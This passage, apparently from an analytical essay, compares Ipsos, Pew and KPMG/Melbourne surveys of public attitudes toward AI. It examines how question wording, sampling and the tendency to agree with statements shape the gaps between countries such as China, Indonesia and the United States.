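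This comparison can't go back to 2022, because Ipsos asked about a different list of things that year and its printed question mentions only "better or worse". In 2022, 77% expected AI to improve entertainment for them and their families, compared with 51% in 2024. But in 2024, 27% said their entertainment options would stay the same, and 80% of those who answered either "better" or "worse" said "better". The extra answer option could therefore explain the whole drop. It also means that the survey has no usable measure of whether optimism about AI's effects on society rose after 2022.

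The benefits question doesn't cover catastrophic risks or regulation either. Someone who finds today's AI products useful can still fear what more powerful systems might do, or want strict rules. In Ipsos's 2025 report, Indonesia had both the highest share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks (85%) and the highest share who agreed that companies should have to disclose when a product uses AI (91%).

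Americans' answers can vary a lot depending on what they are asked about. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, only 10% of Americans consider AI's impact on society today positive, 35% consider it negative, and a majority call it mixed. Yet 38% agreed with the benefits statement in the 2026 wave.

### Why China and Indonesia score twice as high as the United States and Canada

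In 2024, agreement on the benefits question was at least 40 points higher in China and Indonesia than in the United States and Canada. The better-connected samples in China and Indonesia probably explain part of this gap, but people with high and low education differed by only 14 points in the 2022 wave, which is far too little to explain all of it. The difference by occupation was slightly larger in that wave, when 64% of senior executives and decision makers agreed, compared with 47% of people without a job.

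But these comparisons include only people whom Ipsos reached, and it may miss a large part of the population. In spring 2025, 91% of its Indonesian respondents said they had a good understanding of AI. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, interviewed a nationally representative sample of Indonesians face to face that year, and 43% had heard nothing at all about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). We can infer very little about those people from Ipsos's Indonesian figure, and we can't use the 14-point education gap to work out how they would have answered.

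Still, South Korea's sample isn't skewed in this way, and agreement there was 27 points higher than in the United States, so the samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another possible explanation is that people in some countries are more inclined to agree with any survey statement, a tendency researchers call acquiescence. This would raise agreement with "AI makes me nervous" as well as with "AI has more benefits than drawbacks", yet only 34% of Chinese respondents said they were nervous, the second-lowest share of the 32 countries.

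A rough way to estimate acquiescence is to average the shares who are excited and nervous, since a habit of agreeing would push up both:

| 2024 wave | Excited | Nervous | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 76% | 52% | 64% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 48% | 62% |
| China | 80% | 34% | 57% |
| Canada | 37% | 63% | 50% |
| United States | 34% | 64% | 49% |
| Japan | 47% | 25% | 36% |

On this measure, acquiescence might account for about 8 points of China's gap with the United States and about 13 points of Indonesia's. These figures may be too high, because people can be both excited and nervous. Japan's low average suggests that its respondents are reluctant to agree with either statement, so its 48% on the benefits question may understate how favourably they view AI.

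The question about the economy doesn't ask people to agree with a statement. In 2024, 72% of Chinese and 54% of Indonesian respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy, compared with 24% of Americans and 18% of Canadians. These gaps are about as wide as those on the benefits question, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, can't be the main explanation.

Ipsos argued in 2025 that expected economic gains are perhaps the most compelling reason for the differences between countries. It also found that the median age of each population was not the main factor. Across the 32 countries in the 2024 wave, expecting a better economy correlates strongly (0.87) with agreeing with the benefits statement. Exceptions include South Korea and Türkiye, where about two-thirds agreed with the statement but only about a third expected a better economy.

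I would expect a high correlation here even if economic hopes explained little, because a better economy is one of AI's possible benefits, so people are partly answering the same question twice. The finding also doesn't explain why people in China expect so much more economic benefit than people in Canada.

Trust in government is the other explanation that Ipsos explored in 2025. It asked whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 81% did in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States. Its 2025 report has no results for China. Agreement on the benefits question tended to be higher in countries with more trust, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 30 countries. Acquiescence may inflate this correlation, since people answered both questions by agreeing or disagreeing with a favourable statement.

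Ipsos also suggested that low trust could account for some of the nervousness in the United States. That may be true, but across countries, trust in government and nervousness are almost uncorrelated (0.04). Singapore had the highest trust, but 58% of its respondents were nervous, more than the average of 53%. In Japan, only 32% trusted the government to regulate AI, and 29% were nervous, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

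These are correlations between countries, and countries that differ in trust also differ in income, politics, news coverage and much else. The correlations don't show that the individuals who trust their government are the ones who like AI. At the individual level, Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. That could be because trust makes people more enthusiastic, because enthusiasm makes them less worried about regulation, or because a generally positive outlook produces both.

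In 2026, Ipsos also suggested that attachment to the status quo may affect how people see AI. This is plausible, since people who like their lives as they are have more to lose from a technology that might change those lives. National wealth alone can't explain people's views, though, because 73% of respondents in Singapore, a rich country, saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2025. A proper test would measure people's attachment to the status quo and compare individuals within the same country.

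The samples and respondents' tendency to agree with statements probably make the gap look wider than it is, but a real difference in opinion very likely remains. Economic hopes and trust in government correlate with that difference, but nobody has shown that either causes it.

### What other surveys find

Pew's 25-country survey is a useful check because it doesn't rely on people who have chosen to join an online panel. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and in Australia through a panel recruited by probability sampling. In the United States, it asked this question of 5,023 members of a panel that it recruits through random sampling of home addresses. The survey did not include China.

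Pew Research Center (2026) also words its question differently, asking how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Across countries, a median of 16% were more excited, 34% were more concerned and 42% were equally both. In *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), a chapter of the 25-country report, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi note that "more excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

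Here are some results from the two surveys in 2025:

| | Ipsos: more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos: excited | Pew: more excited | Pew: equally both | Pew: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 85% | 80% | 14% | 49% | 32% |
| South Korea | 67% | 69% | 22% | 61% | 16% |
| Brazil | 58% | 57% | 10% | 37% | 48% |
| Germany | 49% | 45% | 17% | 53% | 29% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 39% | 16% | 48% | 34% |
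| United States | 42% | 38% | 10% | 38% | 50% |

The effect of the wording is clearest in South Korea, because both organisations aim to represent the general population there. In Ipsos's survey, 69% of South Koreans were excited about AI products, but in Pew's only 22% were more excited than concerned. Most of the difference probably comes from people with mixed feelings. Ipsos lets them agree both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous, while Pew offers a middle option, which 61% of South Koreans chose.

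Ipsos and Pew used different samples as well as different questions in Indonesia and Brazil. Indonesians are twice as favourable as the Dutch in Ipsos's survey, but the two are almost the same in Pew's. Brazilians look much more optimistic than Americans in Ipsos's survey but almost exactly as worried in Pew's.

Across the 21 countries in both surveys, Ipsos's benefits figure correlates only weakly (0.17) with the share of people who are mainly excited in Pew's survey. Its correlation with the share who are mainly concerned is −0.44, so people in countries that score high on the benefits question tend to be somewhat less worried. Both calculations use rounded percentages. Pew's results are some evidence that the differences between countries are real, but also that Ipsos's ranking depends a lot on its question and samples.

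Whether optimism appears to be rising or falling can depend on the question. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited had risen from 38% in 2022 to 52%. Pew's figure was 50% in June 2025 and 52% again in June 2026, when 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet Americans' agreement with Ipsos's benefits statement rose between the 2022 and 2025 waves, then partly fell back. Americans may have become both more worried about AI and slightly more likely to think its products are worthwhile.

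In a third survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. They ran the survey with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG from November 2024 to January 2025. More than half of respondents were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. But 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it.

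In a survey of 47 countries, Australia had the lowest share of people who agreed that the benefits of using AI outweigh the risks, at 30% according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Ipsos, which asked about "drawbacks" instead of "risks", found 44% agreement in Australia a few months before that survey and 47% a few months after it, and several countries scored lower both times. "Risks" may bring to mind serious harms that haven't happened yet, while "drawbacks" may suggest everyday annoyances. The two surveys also drew different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.
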